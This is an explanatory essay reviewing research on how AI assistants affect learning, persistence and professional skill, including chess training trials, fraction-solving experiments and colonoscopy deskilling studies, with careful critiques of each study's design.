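Many of the students at Middlebury limited how much help they took. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the ChatGPT conversations. It classified 49% of the users as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work for them. The rest did some of each or went off topic. About a third of the students who were free to use the ChatGPT account never used it.

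Keen chess players managed less well. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani with over 200 members of chess clubs. The players trained against a chess program matched to their level. At important positions, the software alerted them that a best move existed without showing it, then gave feedback after they moved. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a web page about the software, the two randomly chosen groups differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move.

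Players without the button improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, and players with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training ended.

Both groups had AI help, so the trial compares two kinds of help, and no randomly chosen group trained without any. Poulidis and his co-workers also looked at club players outside the trial who never had the software. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that both groups in the trial learned more than those players. That comparison is weaker, because people who sign up for 12 weeks of paid training may be keener than those who don't, and the players in the trial also got extra practice. Still, nothing in the trial suggests that players with the button would have been better off without the software, though they learned much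 less than they could have.

Part of the reason is that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games. Many of them said that using it made the training feel less rewarding. If improvement rose in proportion to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%, which would explain a little under half of the gap. The rest presumably comes from what happened during the games. Asking for the move did the most harm in positions that were hard but solvable for the player, and little harm in positions that were trivial or far too difficult, as one would expect from Nadia and Omar's equation.

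The players knew that relying on the button wouldn't make them better at chess, but they pressed it more as the trial went on, from about five times a game in the first week to about 11 in the twelfth. One of them told the researchers that it "won't win me games against humans later on". When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button chose to have no tips at all, more than chose any other option. Glessmer takes this as a wish to avoid the temptation. Having the button did less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but it still harmed them. Stronger players were no better at resisting it than weaker ones.

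People can also ask for help at the wrong moments. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform who could get AI feedback on their play. Players were far more likely to ask for it after succeeding than after failing. Yet feedback on failures was followed by better play, and feedback on successes by worse play. Riedl and Bogert didn't assign the feedback at random, but the pattern fits a common human failing, which is to go over wins rather than losses because it is more pleasant.

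*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people in a logic-puzzle experiment with a simulated assistant asked for help more often when each request cost less, and that those who asked for help did worse after the assistant was gone. People who find logic puzzles hard probably ask for more help, so asking may not have caused all of that difference. Even when told to work without AI, between a quarter and a third of the participants in two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it, and the researchers had to switch to another recruitment service and check screen recordings.

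One experiment suggests that learners sometimes do better when they control the help. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises work by Fischer and co-workers, who let some students use an AI tutor from the start and made others study alone first. Students with free access learned more. They asked short, frequent questions as their understanding grew, while those who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available. Contractor and Reyes note that this tutor drew on the course text. An early explanation can make later study more useful, because a student who misunderstands the second page of a text may get little from the next ten. But the gains went mainly to students who started with little knowledge of the subject and to those who managed their own studying well.

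So it is too strong to say that users in general don't ration help, though many don't. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment and in Contractor and Reyes's, about half of the people who used the assistant used it mostly to understand the work. In Turkey, most conversations with GPT Base included a request for the answer or a restatement of the question. Incentives may explain some of this difference. The Turkish pupils' practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to copy, while the students at Middlebury could win money for doing well on the tests that followed. But Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work as fast as they could, and seven of their programmers still asked only about concepts. The chess players pressed the button more and more, even though they had every reason to want to improve.

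### Why the results differ

The trials differ in what the AI could take over, in what the researchers tested afterwards and in how long they waited:

| Trial | What the AI could do | Test without AI | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Solve the practice problems | Similar problems | Same session |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write and correct the code | Quiz on the code library | Same session |
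| Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani | Reveal the best move | Unaided chess | After 12 weeks, and again weeks later |
| Cruces and colleagues | Analyse the problem and draft the reply | Questions on the same problem | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain the topic and draft the essay | New questions and a new essay | Same session for questions; a week later for both |

How much people learn seems to depend largely on whether they hand over the same work that the test later requires. A Turkish pupil who let GPT Base solve a problem missed practice at the type of problem on the exam. A Middlebury student who let ChatGPT draft a paragraph about carbon capture missed some writing practice, but the test asked about carbon capture, and she could use the time she saved to read about it. Someone who hopes to become a better writer would need to worry about the lost writing practice.

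Students who had AI do the work for them wrote much better first essays than students without AI, by about 0.54 standard deviations. A week later, writing alone, they did only slightly better on average. Assisted work can therefore be a misleading guide to how well students write on their own. The results don't suggest that offloading the writing harmed their skills, since harm should have made the later essays worse. But one session is probably too short to damage a skill that people have practised since childhood.

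The type of help also matters. The Turkish classes with hints did better on the exam than those with an open chatbot, and the chess players who got only alerts improved more than those who could also see the move. This evidence is fairly good because researchers assigned the help at random in both studies. In the March edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded that tutoring tools that guide students step by step look more promising than general-purpose ones. They warned that AI can make learning easier and more pleasant while reducing deeper thinking.

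The role of the user's own effort is harder to determine because people choose how hard to try. Cruces and colleagues grouped their AI users by how much they relied on the assistant and how much time and effort they put in. Those who relied on it heavily wrote good replies whether or not they tried hard, but they did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had also worked at the task.

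Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied what people typed to an AI assistant. In the study, 139 people played the end of a game of Connect Four with the assistant and then played a similar position alone. Another 111 did the same with Othello, except that they played two positions alone. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, always had the best next move and would give it to anyone who asked. Everyone therefore had access to equally good advice, but people used it in different ways.

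People who put their own reasoning into words, for instance by saying what they thought a move would achieve, tended to play better afterwards (a correlation of +0.36), while those who simply asked for the move tended to play worse (−0.22). People also did somewhat better later when the assistant explained the position than when it supplied the next move. These correlations are modest. The new positions also called for much the same strategy as the old ones, so we can't tell from these results whether the habit of putting reasoning into words would help in an unfamiliar game.

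Thinking aloud may not have caused the difference, since someone who already sees more on the board has more to say about it. Li and colleagues excluded self-described skilled players and recorded everyone's first move before the assistant became available, but a single move is a crude measure of ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises the same objection to Shen and Tamkin's patterns of use, noting that stronger or more motivated learners may choose to ask for explanations. The same caution applies to the Middlebury students. Those who worked with the AI did only slightly better on a test a week later than those who had it do the work (gains of 0.29 and 0.19 standard deviations over students without AI), and with so few students in each category, that difference could easily be chance.

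Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to think aloud or to ask for answers. Until they do, the trials that varied the type of help are better evidence. They make it likely that effort contributes to learning, because hints and alerts, unlike revealed answers, leave the learner something to do.

People may also use AI to put in less time, and most short experiments can't detect this. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes and little else to do, and both groups used nearly all of the time. Contractor and Reyes point out that AI could help people learn more per hour and still leave them knowing less if they stop sooner. They cite research by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and with unusually high marks, probably because AI had done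 it for them.

Because the studies differ so much, an average of their results is of limited use. Contractor and Reyes averaged their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average combines the Turkish pupils who did worse after using an open chatbot with classes that gained from teacher-guided chatbot practice. A school can't apply it without knowing which group its own pupils would resemble. Many other averages deserve less trust. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 reviews that combined research on AI in education. All 39 were positive, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

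The delay before the test could also change the answer. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, rereading had an early advantage that reversed within a week. If AI help works the same way, tests in the same session would make it look better than it is. That possibility is a reason for caution about Cruces and colleagues' finding of no harm, and it means that Bastani and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin may have measured less than the full loss.

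Results after longer delays are mixed, though. The Middlebury students kept most of their advantage for a week. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 120-person experiment by Barcaui in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Liu and colleagues tested people soon after the help ended and also found a loss, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

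A delayed test after one study session also can't show what happens when people keep using AI for months. The chess trial comes closest to showing this, and its players relied on the button more as the weeks went by. A trial in which everyone uses an assistant once would miss that increase, so it might underestimate the harm to people who start out using it carefully.

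## What happens to skill over months of AI use at work

Most people in those trials were learning something new, so they risked never forming a skill. A doctor or accountant with twenty years' practice already has the skill but could lose it, which is called deskilling. Researchers have to follow people at work for months or years to detect deskilling, and few have done so.

### Why rarely used skills suffer most

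In the Bjorks' theory, disuse lowers retrieval strength but leaves storage strength intact. A nurse who hasn't worked out a dose by hand for two years may hesitate and muddle the steps, then recover the method after a few attempts. On an ordinary shift this delays her by a few minutes, but in an emergency she may have time for only one attempt.

Automation makes it more likely that a worker will have gone a long time without practice when she has to do a job by hand. Suppose a technician does a job 20 times a week, or about 1,000 times a year, and a new tool then handles all but one case in 1,000. She now does the job by hand once a year. If the tool improves and fails a tenth as often, she does it once a decade. The cases that still reach her will also tend to be unusual, so she gets harder problems as well as less practice.

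The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate whatever they can, then leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching gives the operator little practice at controlling the process. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, which their successors would not have done. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most spending on training.

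In an early test in 2014, Stephen Casner and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives navigation and recalling procedures as examples of what had degraded. Other research has found losses in pilots' manual skills too. Casner's team had no record of how well the same pilots flew earlier in their careers, so the study shows which skills were weak more clearly than how much they had declined.

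Even routine office skills can fade if people go long enough without using them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on automated software that did not use AI. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several ordinary parts of their job.

Sometimes an older skill is needed less often. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the patient up. Patients with the other complications still need a surgeon who can perform open surgery.

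### Fewer adenomas found in Poland

The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

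*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a randomised trial, so they used the tool only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

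Before they had the tool, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference.

Lenharo presents this as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", but the study's design can't support so strong a claim. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same period, and there were several. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme. The clinics gave the freed-up appointments to patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat younger and more of them were men. Statistical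 adjustment can deal with differences in age and sex, but the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been sent for the examination, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data from similar clinics that never had the tool, so they couldn't tell how much of the Polish drop was due to AI. If the detection rate at such clinics had fallen from 28% to 23% over the same winter, AI could account for only about one point of the drop. If it had stayed at 28%, the case against AI would be much stronger. The random switching between days doesn't solve this, because the same doctors worked on both kinds of day and all of them had been exposed to the tool.

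It is also puzzling that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than before they started using it, though that difference could be chance. An earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about 20%. If the doctors' own rate had fallen to 22.4%, a boost of that size would bring it to about 27%, close to the observed 25.3%. But the calculation would be the same if the doctors were as skilled as before and their new patients had fewer adenomas.

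Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of about 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people become less motivated and focused when they are used to having support. They cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms became worse at detecting cancers when they expected help from AI. A lapse of attention harms a patient as much as lost skill does, but a doctor could probably correct it much faster.

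van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, offer a milder reading that they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the tool to spot growths may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes dangerous only if hospitals let unaided skill lapse, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors had become better at anything else, so reallocation remains a guess. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own work "hypothesis-generating".

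This result could also change how doctors read other trials. Many trials measure the benefit of AI by comparing examinations done with it and without it. If regular exposure to AI makes doctors worse at examinations without it, part of the apparent benefit comes from that decline.

### Two studies that found no decline

Researchers in Norway have since tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The new study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

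| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool. Their later figure was also higher than their original one, but almost none of that gain remained after adjusting for changes in their patients. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage. The margin of error for their before-and-after difference runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore seems unlikely in this group, but a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

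Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may wear off after doctors stop using the tool. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on AI enough to get worse without it. It didn't improve their results, and some doctors found its alerts irritating.

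*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in the rooms without AI, while those with low rates showed no clear change. Three years is a much better period than three months for studying deskilling, but doctors also gain experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team adds that its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from any skill they gained by using it.

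A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI improved detection while it was in use. It identifies how well doctors perform without AI after training with it as the priority for future research. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were learning an unfamiliar library, so their low quiz scores don't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

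### What support agents could do when the AI failed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) suggests that people can learn from an assistant at work. It covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. Some agents got an assistant that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. Its developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those by the best agents. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled and newer agents gained the most.

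When the assistant crashed, for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, agents still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they ever had it. This suggests they had learned from its suggestions, since agents who had merely been passing them on should have slowed to their old pace or worse. The pattern over time also looks like learning, because the speedup was barely present in agents who lost the assistant after one month but clear in those who lost it after three. The gains appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them.

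The speed-up during outages was larger than the 10% to 15% that agents gained while the assistant was working. Losing a useful tool is unlikely to make people faster, so some of the difference is probably noise, or agents got easier questions during the outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of both problems. They also recorded how long each chat took but not whether it solved the customer's problem, and a short chat can leave the problem unsolved. The outages are therefore decent evidence that agents' ability didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that they became more skilled.

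These agents also did much of the work themselves. On normal days, 30% to 40% of chats came with no suggestions, and agents at first followed only about a third of the suggestions they did get. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that an agent who edits a suggested reply and then sees how the customer reacts gets feedback that a pupil copying a solution does not. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results from chess and mathematics, where people learned more when the AI left some of the work to them.

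The data are also old. The firm introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, two years before ChatGPT, and built it on OpenAI's GPT-3. A current model could handle many of these chats on its own, which would leave agents far less to practise. The best agents already had reason for caution, since the quality of their conversations fell slightly while they followed the suggestions more and more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a similar split, with customers' ratings rising for the weakest agents and falling for the strongest. It measured work done with the assistant and left long-run learning and deskilling to future research.

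### Fear of losing skills

Lenharo reports that in a June 2026 survey of American health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. According to Tanner, Eric Poon of Duke Health told a conference that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is unavailable.

Those answers show worry, which is a poor measure of skill. A doctor may feel lost without a familiar screen and still find as many adenomas. Conversely, the Turkish pupils who practised with an open chatbot did worse on their exam without thinking they had learned less. The survey still gives hospitals a reason to test their staff, most of whom would presumably like to know the results.

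### What a convincing study would need

The best design would randomly assign doctors, or whole clinics, to work with or without AI for at least a year. Randomly choosing days or patients isn't enough, as the Polish case shows. Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in a random order. Those need fewer doctors, but if a skill takes a long time to return, the loss from a period with AI will carry over into the period without it, a problem that separate groups avoid. A third group could use AI but also practice regularly with it switched off, to test whether that protects skill.

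Everyone would take the same unaided test, on cases new to them, at the start and every few months after. As with Ana and Ben, the important comparison is between the groups' unaided scores. Trattner, who designs such tests for people checking claims online, warns that the immediate drop in scores when people lose the tool should not be treated as a loss of skill. The test should include rare emergencies, in a simulator if necessary, because a year of ordinary cases may contain none.

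The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need about 800 colonoscopies in each group. To detect a fall of two percentage points, they need about 7,800 in each group. They would need still more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. A small study that finds no significant decline may have missed a real one, so researchers should decide beforehand the smallest loss that would matter to patients.

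Finally, researchers should take the AI away from some of the doctors who had it and keep testing them. Doctors who return to their old rate within a few days had probably stopped paying attention, while those who need weeks of practice had lost some of the skill.

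## Whether getting answers makes people give up sooner

Someone who does worse after losing an assistant may have less skill than before, or may be making less effort. Persistence means continuing to try at a hard task when giving up is allowed, and it can vary separately from ability. An ordinary test gives the same zero to a pupil who knows how to multiply fractions but doesn't try and to one who spends ten minutes on the problem and gets it wrong.

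Liu and colleagues used a "skip" button to try to distinguish giving up on a problem from being unable to solve it. In three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, some people practised with an assistant and others without, and then everyone worked alone. The pay was fixed and people knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping a problem only saved them time. The researchers therefore treat a skip as a decision not to make the effort.

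Counting skips is a reasonable way to measure persistence, but it doesn't isolate persistence completely. Some skips reflect ability, since a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions may see no point in guessing. Someone who has given up can also type any number to reach the next screen, and in the fraction experiments, that would have counted as an attempt. Other psychologists avoid the first problem by timing how long people keep working on a puzzle that, unknown to them, has no solution, so being good at puzzles can't help anyone finish sooner.

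### Three experiments with a skip button

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and ended with ones like (1/2 × 3/5) + (2/3 × 3/4). Some, chosen at random, had a chat assistant in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Anyone in either group who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. After the 12 problems, the assistant disappeared and everyone did three more without help.

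The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and some corrections to the design. The third gave 201 people reading questions, each about two short texts that took different positions on a topic. In all three, people solved more and skipped less while they had the assistant. On the final problems, the order reversed:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
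|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has the largest gap in solved problems and the most serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people who had the assistant could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who had worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant. The AI group therefore kept weak students of the kind removed from the other group.

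The exclusions could explain the entire result. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the full groups would have averaged about 55% with the assistant and 54% without it. Assuming zero is the worst case, since some of those people had only failed the attention check. Still, someone who solves two of 12 practice problems probably won't do well on the next three, so the first experiment is weak evidence by itself.

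In the second experiment, the researchers added three easy problems at the start, before anyone had help, and dropped people who got all three wrong. This and the attention check removed 41 people from each group. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also remained among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

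People skipped 10% after using AI and 7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, using AI could have led to anything from about 2 percentage points fewer skips to about 6 points more. So the largest fraction experiment, which was also better designed, supports the claim that people solved less after using AI, but it doesn't show whether they gave up more.

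The reading experiment found a clear difference in skipping, but it depends on a small number of people. The 85 people in the AI group had three questions each, so their 8% skip rate is about 20 skips, which seven people could produce by skipping every question. When the researchers removed the group's two lowest scorers as a check, its skip rate fell to 6%, still well above the other group's 1%. In a rough precision-weighted average of the second and third experiments, skipping increased by 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.32. There is probably a small effect, and it may be very small.

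Liu and colleagues scored skipped problems as wrong answers, so the measures of skipping and solving overlap. In each experiment, the extra skips equal about half of the gap in solved problems. Giving up would therefore explain at most about half of the lower scores, even if people could have solved every problem they skipped. The rest comes from problems they tried and got wrong.

### People who wanted answers and people who wanted hints

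At the end of the second experiment, the people who had the assistant reported how they had used it. Most had asked mainly for answers:

| How people practised | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked it for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had the assistant but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |

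People chose whether to ask the assistant for answers or hints, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start, so asking for answers may not be what made them give up. Liu and colleagues say that the differences between the groups are not necessarily causal. The groups had solved and skipped similar numbers of problems on the opening test, but that test had only three easy sums, so it is a poor measure of who will persist with a hard one.

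The results for people who ignored the assistant show how much such choices can matter. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the people without an assistant, though both groups had practised by hand. The assistant can't have taught them anything, because they hardly used it. They most likely did better because people who turn down answers tend to be better at fractions or more interested in them. People who asked for answers scored 12 points below the group without an assistant, and the same kind of self-selection could account for much of that gap.

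The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered the assistant and everyone who wasn't, because the researchers chose at random who was offered it. This comparison gives the smaller differences of 6 points in problems solved and 3 points in problems skipped. To find out whether giving hints instead of answers keeps people from giving up sooner, researchers would have to assign people at random to get one or the other, then compare how many problems each group skipped.

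### Missed practice or eroded ability

If the 6-point gap is real, the assistant might have eroded an ability people already had, or its users might have stayed the same while the others improved through practice. The paper's title and abstract suggest harm, and its conclusion warns of "measurable erosion". But the people without an assistant would be expected to improve, because they had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and been shown the correct solution after every mistake.

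That practice also helped with the final problems. The first was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which everyone had seen a few minutes earlier. Two of the three final problems required adding 2/3 and 1/4, a sum that had come up twice during practice. People working alone had probably done it by hand both times, while those who had copied the answers may not have done it at all.

Among people who asked for answers, the share of problems solved was 11 percentage points lower at the end than on the opening test. The opening problems each took one step, while two of the three final ones took more, so anyone who hadn't practised in between should have scored lower, even without losing any ability. The people without an assistant did about as well on the harder problems as on the easy ones, presumably because they had practised.

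A third group that took the opening test, watched a film for ten minutes instead of practising, and then did the final problems would settle the question, but none of the three experiments had one. If this group solved 71% of the final problems, as the AI group did, the assistant only deprived its users of practice. If it solved 77%, as the group that practised without AI did, practice didn't help and the assistant made its users do worse.

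The drop in ability seems much more likely to come from missed practice than from lost knowledge. Ten minutes of reading correct answers seems unlikely to damage an adult's knowledge of fractions, and in the Bjorks' theory even years of disuse leave storage strength intact. Liu and colleagues come close to this view in their introduction, where they ask readers not to treat the results as broad evidence about all tasks and conclude that "at minimum" AI displaces practice. Missing that practice matters for a pupil who is supposed to be learning fractions, but very little for an adult who would otherwise have watched the film.

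Practice could explain some of the skipping too, since people are more willing to attempt a problem when they have just solved several like it. The instructions may also have contributed. In the second experiment, the researchers strongly encouraged people without the assistant to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Pen and paper make a three-step fraction problem much easier, and people who have been urged to take their time have less reason to skip it. This difference in instructions matters because the gap was only 3 points.

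Other features of the experiments may have encouraged people to skip. Participants earned about $3 whether or not they tried, so finishing faster raised their hourly pay. This was true for both groups, but the AI group had just seen how quickly the task could go. The assistant also disappeared partway through without warning, although the opening instructions had mentioned that it would be unavailable for some problems. Losing a useful tool may have annoyed people for a few minutes. In the later experiments, the other group also lost a sidebar, but it held only three worked examples or some reading tips, so losing it would be less annoying than losing an assistant that could answer every problem.

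None of the experiments tested people the next day, when annoyance would have worn off. There is some evidence that the problem can last longer. Chess players who could reveal the best move completed fewer training games over 12 weeks, even though they had signed up to improve.

### Two explanations for giving up

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why an assistant might reduce persistence. The first is that it changes people's sense of how long work should take. If a person gets 11 answers in ten seconds each and then spends 90 seconds solving the twelfth problem by hand, that problem will feel slow to her. It would feel normal to someone who had spent 90 seconds on each of the others. The researchers compare this to the way people get used to improvements in their lives and stop noticing them. They also expect the effect to grow, since each problem a person hands to the assistant makes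 the next unaided one feel more tiring, so she hands that over too.

The second reason is that people lose track of what they can do. A person who works through a hard problem learns the method and also learns that she can solve problems like it. If the assistant always steps in first, she never finds out, and she may give up on something she could have finished.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. The second is also incomplete, because lost self-knowledge would make people give up only if it led them to underestimate their ability, and it can also lead them to overestimate it. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Tutor overestimated how much it had helped them, and that kind of false confidence should make a person more willing to try the next problem.

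Researchers could test both explanations by asking people, just before removing the assistant, how long they expect the next problem to take and how likely they are to solve it. If the first explanation is right, people should skip the most problems right after losing the assistant and fewer as they get used to working without it. Three final problems are too few to show this decline.

### When an adult takes over

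Psychologists have studied a similar question in children, whose parents and teachers often finish things for them. In an experiment by Leonard and colleagues (2021), an adult interrupted 4- and 5-year-olds who were working on a difficult task. The adult told some children that the task was hard and offered to do it for them, and taught others how to do it. The children whose task the adult had taken over gave up sooner on the next one than the children who were taught.

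This is better evidence about persistence than the fraction experiments, because the researchers timed how long children kept trying at a second task they could not solve, so practice at the first wouldn't have let them finish it. The result supports the idea that taking over a task can itself discourage people, at least when they are very young and haven't asked for help.

*Here, Let Me Do It for You* (Sierksma and Brummelman, 2025) reports experiments with 619 Dutch children aged 7 to 9. Each child did six puzzles on a computer and was then told that three answers were right and three wrong, whatever the true score. The computer announced that a researcher would decide whether the child needed help. After half a minute, it gave the child the correct answer to the seventh puzzle, a hint, or no help.

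Across the three experiments, children who received help rated their own ability about 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale than children who received none. They also thought they needed more help. Hints lowered children's opinion of themselves as much as answers did, although teachers usually consider hints more encouraging. About a quarter of the children who had been given the answer later misreported what help they had received, and most of those said they had received none. Sierksma and Brummelman suspect that these children were ashamed.

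So help can make children think less of themselves, as Liu and colleagues' second explanation requires. But two of the experiments timed how long children worked on an unsolvable puzzle, and neither found that those who had received help gave up significantly sooner. In one, the average was 56 seconds, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that receiving the answer shortened this by more than about 9 seconds. In the other, children who had received help did choose fewer hard puzzles when offered a choice between hard and easy ones, by about 0.75 out of four. The online experiment found no such effect.

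Sierksma and Brummelman suggest that their results may conflict with those of Leonard and colleagues because a child who has just seen an adult finish a task may stop trying, expecting the adult to finish the next one too. In their own experiments, no adult was there to take over. If they are right, some of what looks like weak persistence in younger children is a sensible expectation that an adult will do the work. The children also differed in age, and one hint on one puzzle is very little help.

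Neither set of experiments closely resembles asking a chatbot for an answer. The Dutch children hadn't asked for help, and learning that a researcher thought they needed it was probably humiliating. An adult who types "answer?" has chosen to ask, and nobody has judged her. Sierksma and Brummelman leave open whether help would hurt less if children requested it. Many surveys also link intrusive parents to less motivated children, but parents may step in because a child already gives up easily.

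### Learned industriousness

*Learned Industriousness*, by the psychologist Robert Eisenberger (1992), tries to explain why some people work harder than others of similar ability. The theory assumes that effort is normally unpleasant. If a reward regularly follows hard work, the feeling of effort itself becomes slightly rewarding, just as a sound that always comes before food becomes pleasant to an animal. Effort then bothers the person less, even in tasks she has never tried before. The theory also predicts that rewards for easy work, such as answers that take little effort to get, should make low effort more attractive and reduce the value a person has learned to place on high effort.

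Eisenberger thought that the law of least effort had little to do with ordinary life. Harder work usually brings a better reward, so people seldom get to choose between two amounts of effort that bring the same reward. AI assistants make that choice common. A student can now get the same correct answer by working for ten minutes or by typing one line.

In one of his experiments, he and a colleague gave some college students hard anagrams, gave others easy ones, and gave a third group only the answers to read. All the students then worked on visual puzzles that had no solution. Those who had solved hard anagrams kept trying longer than the other groups.

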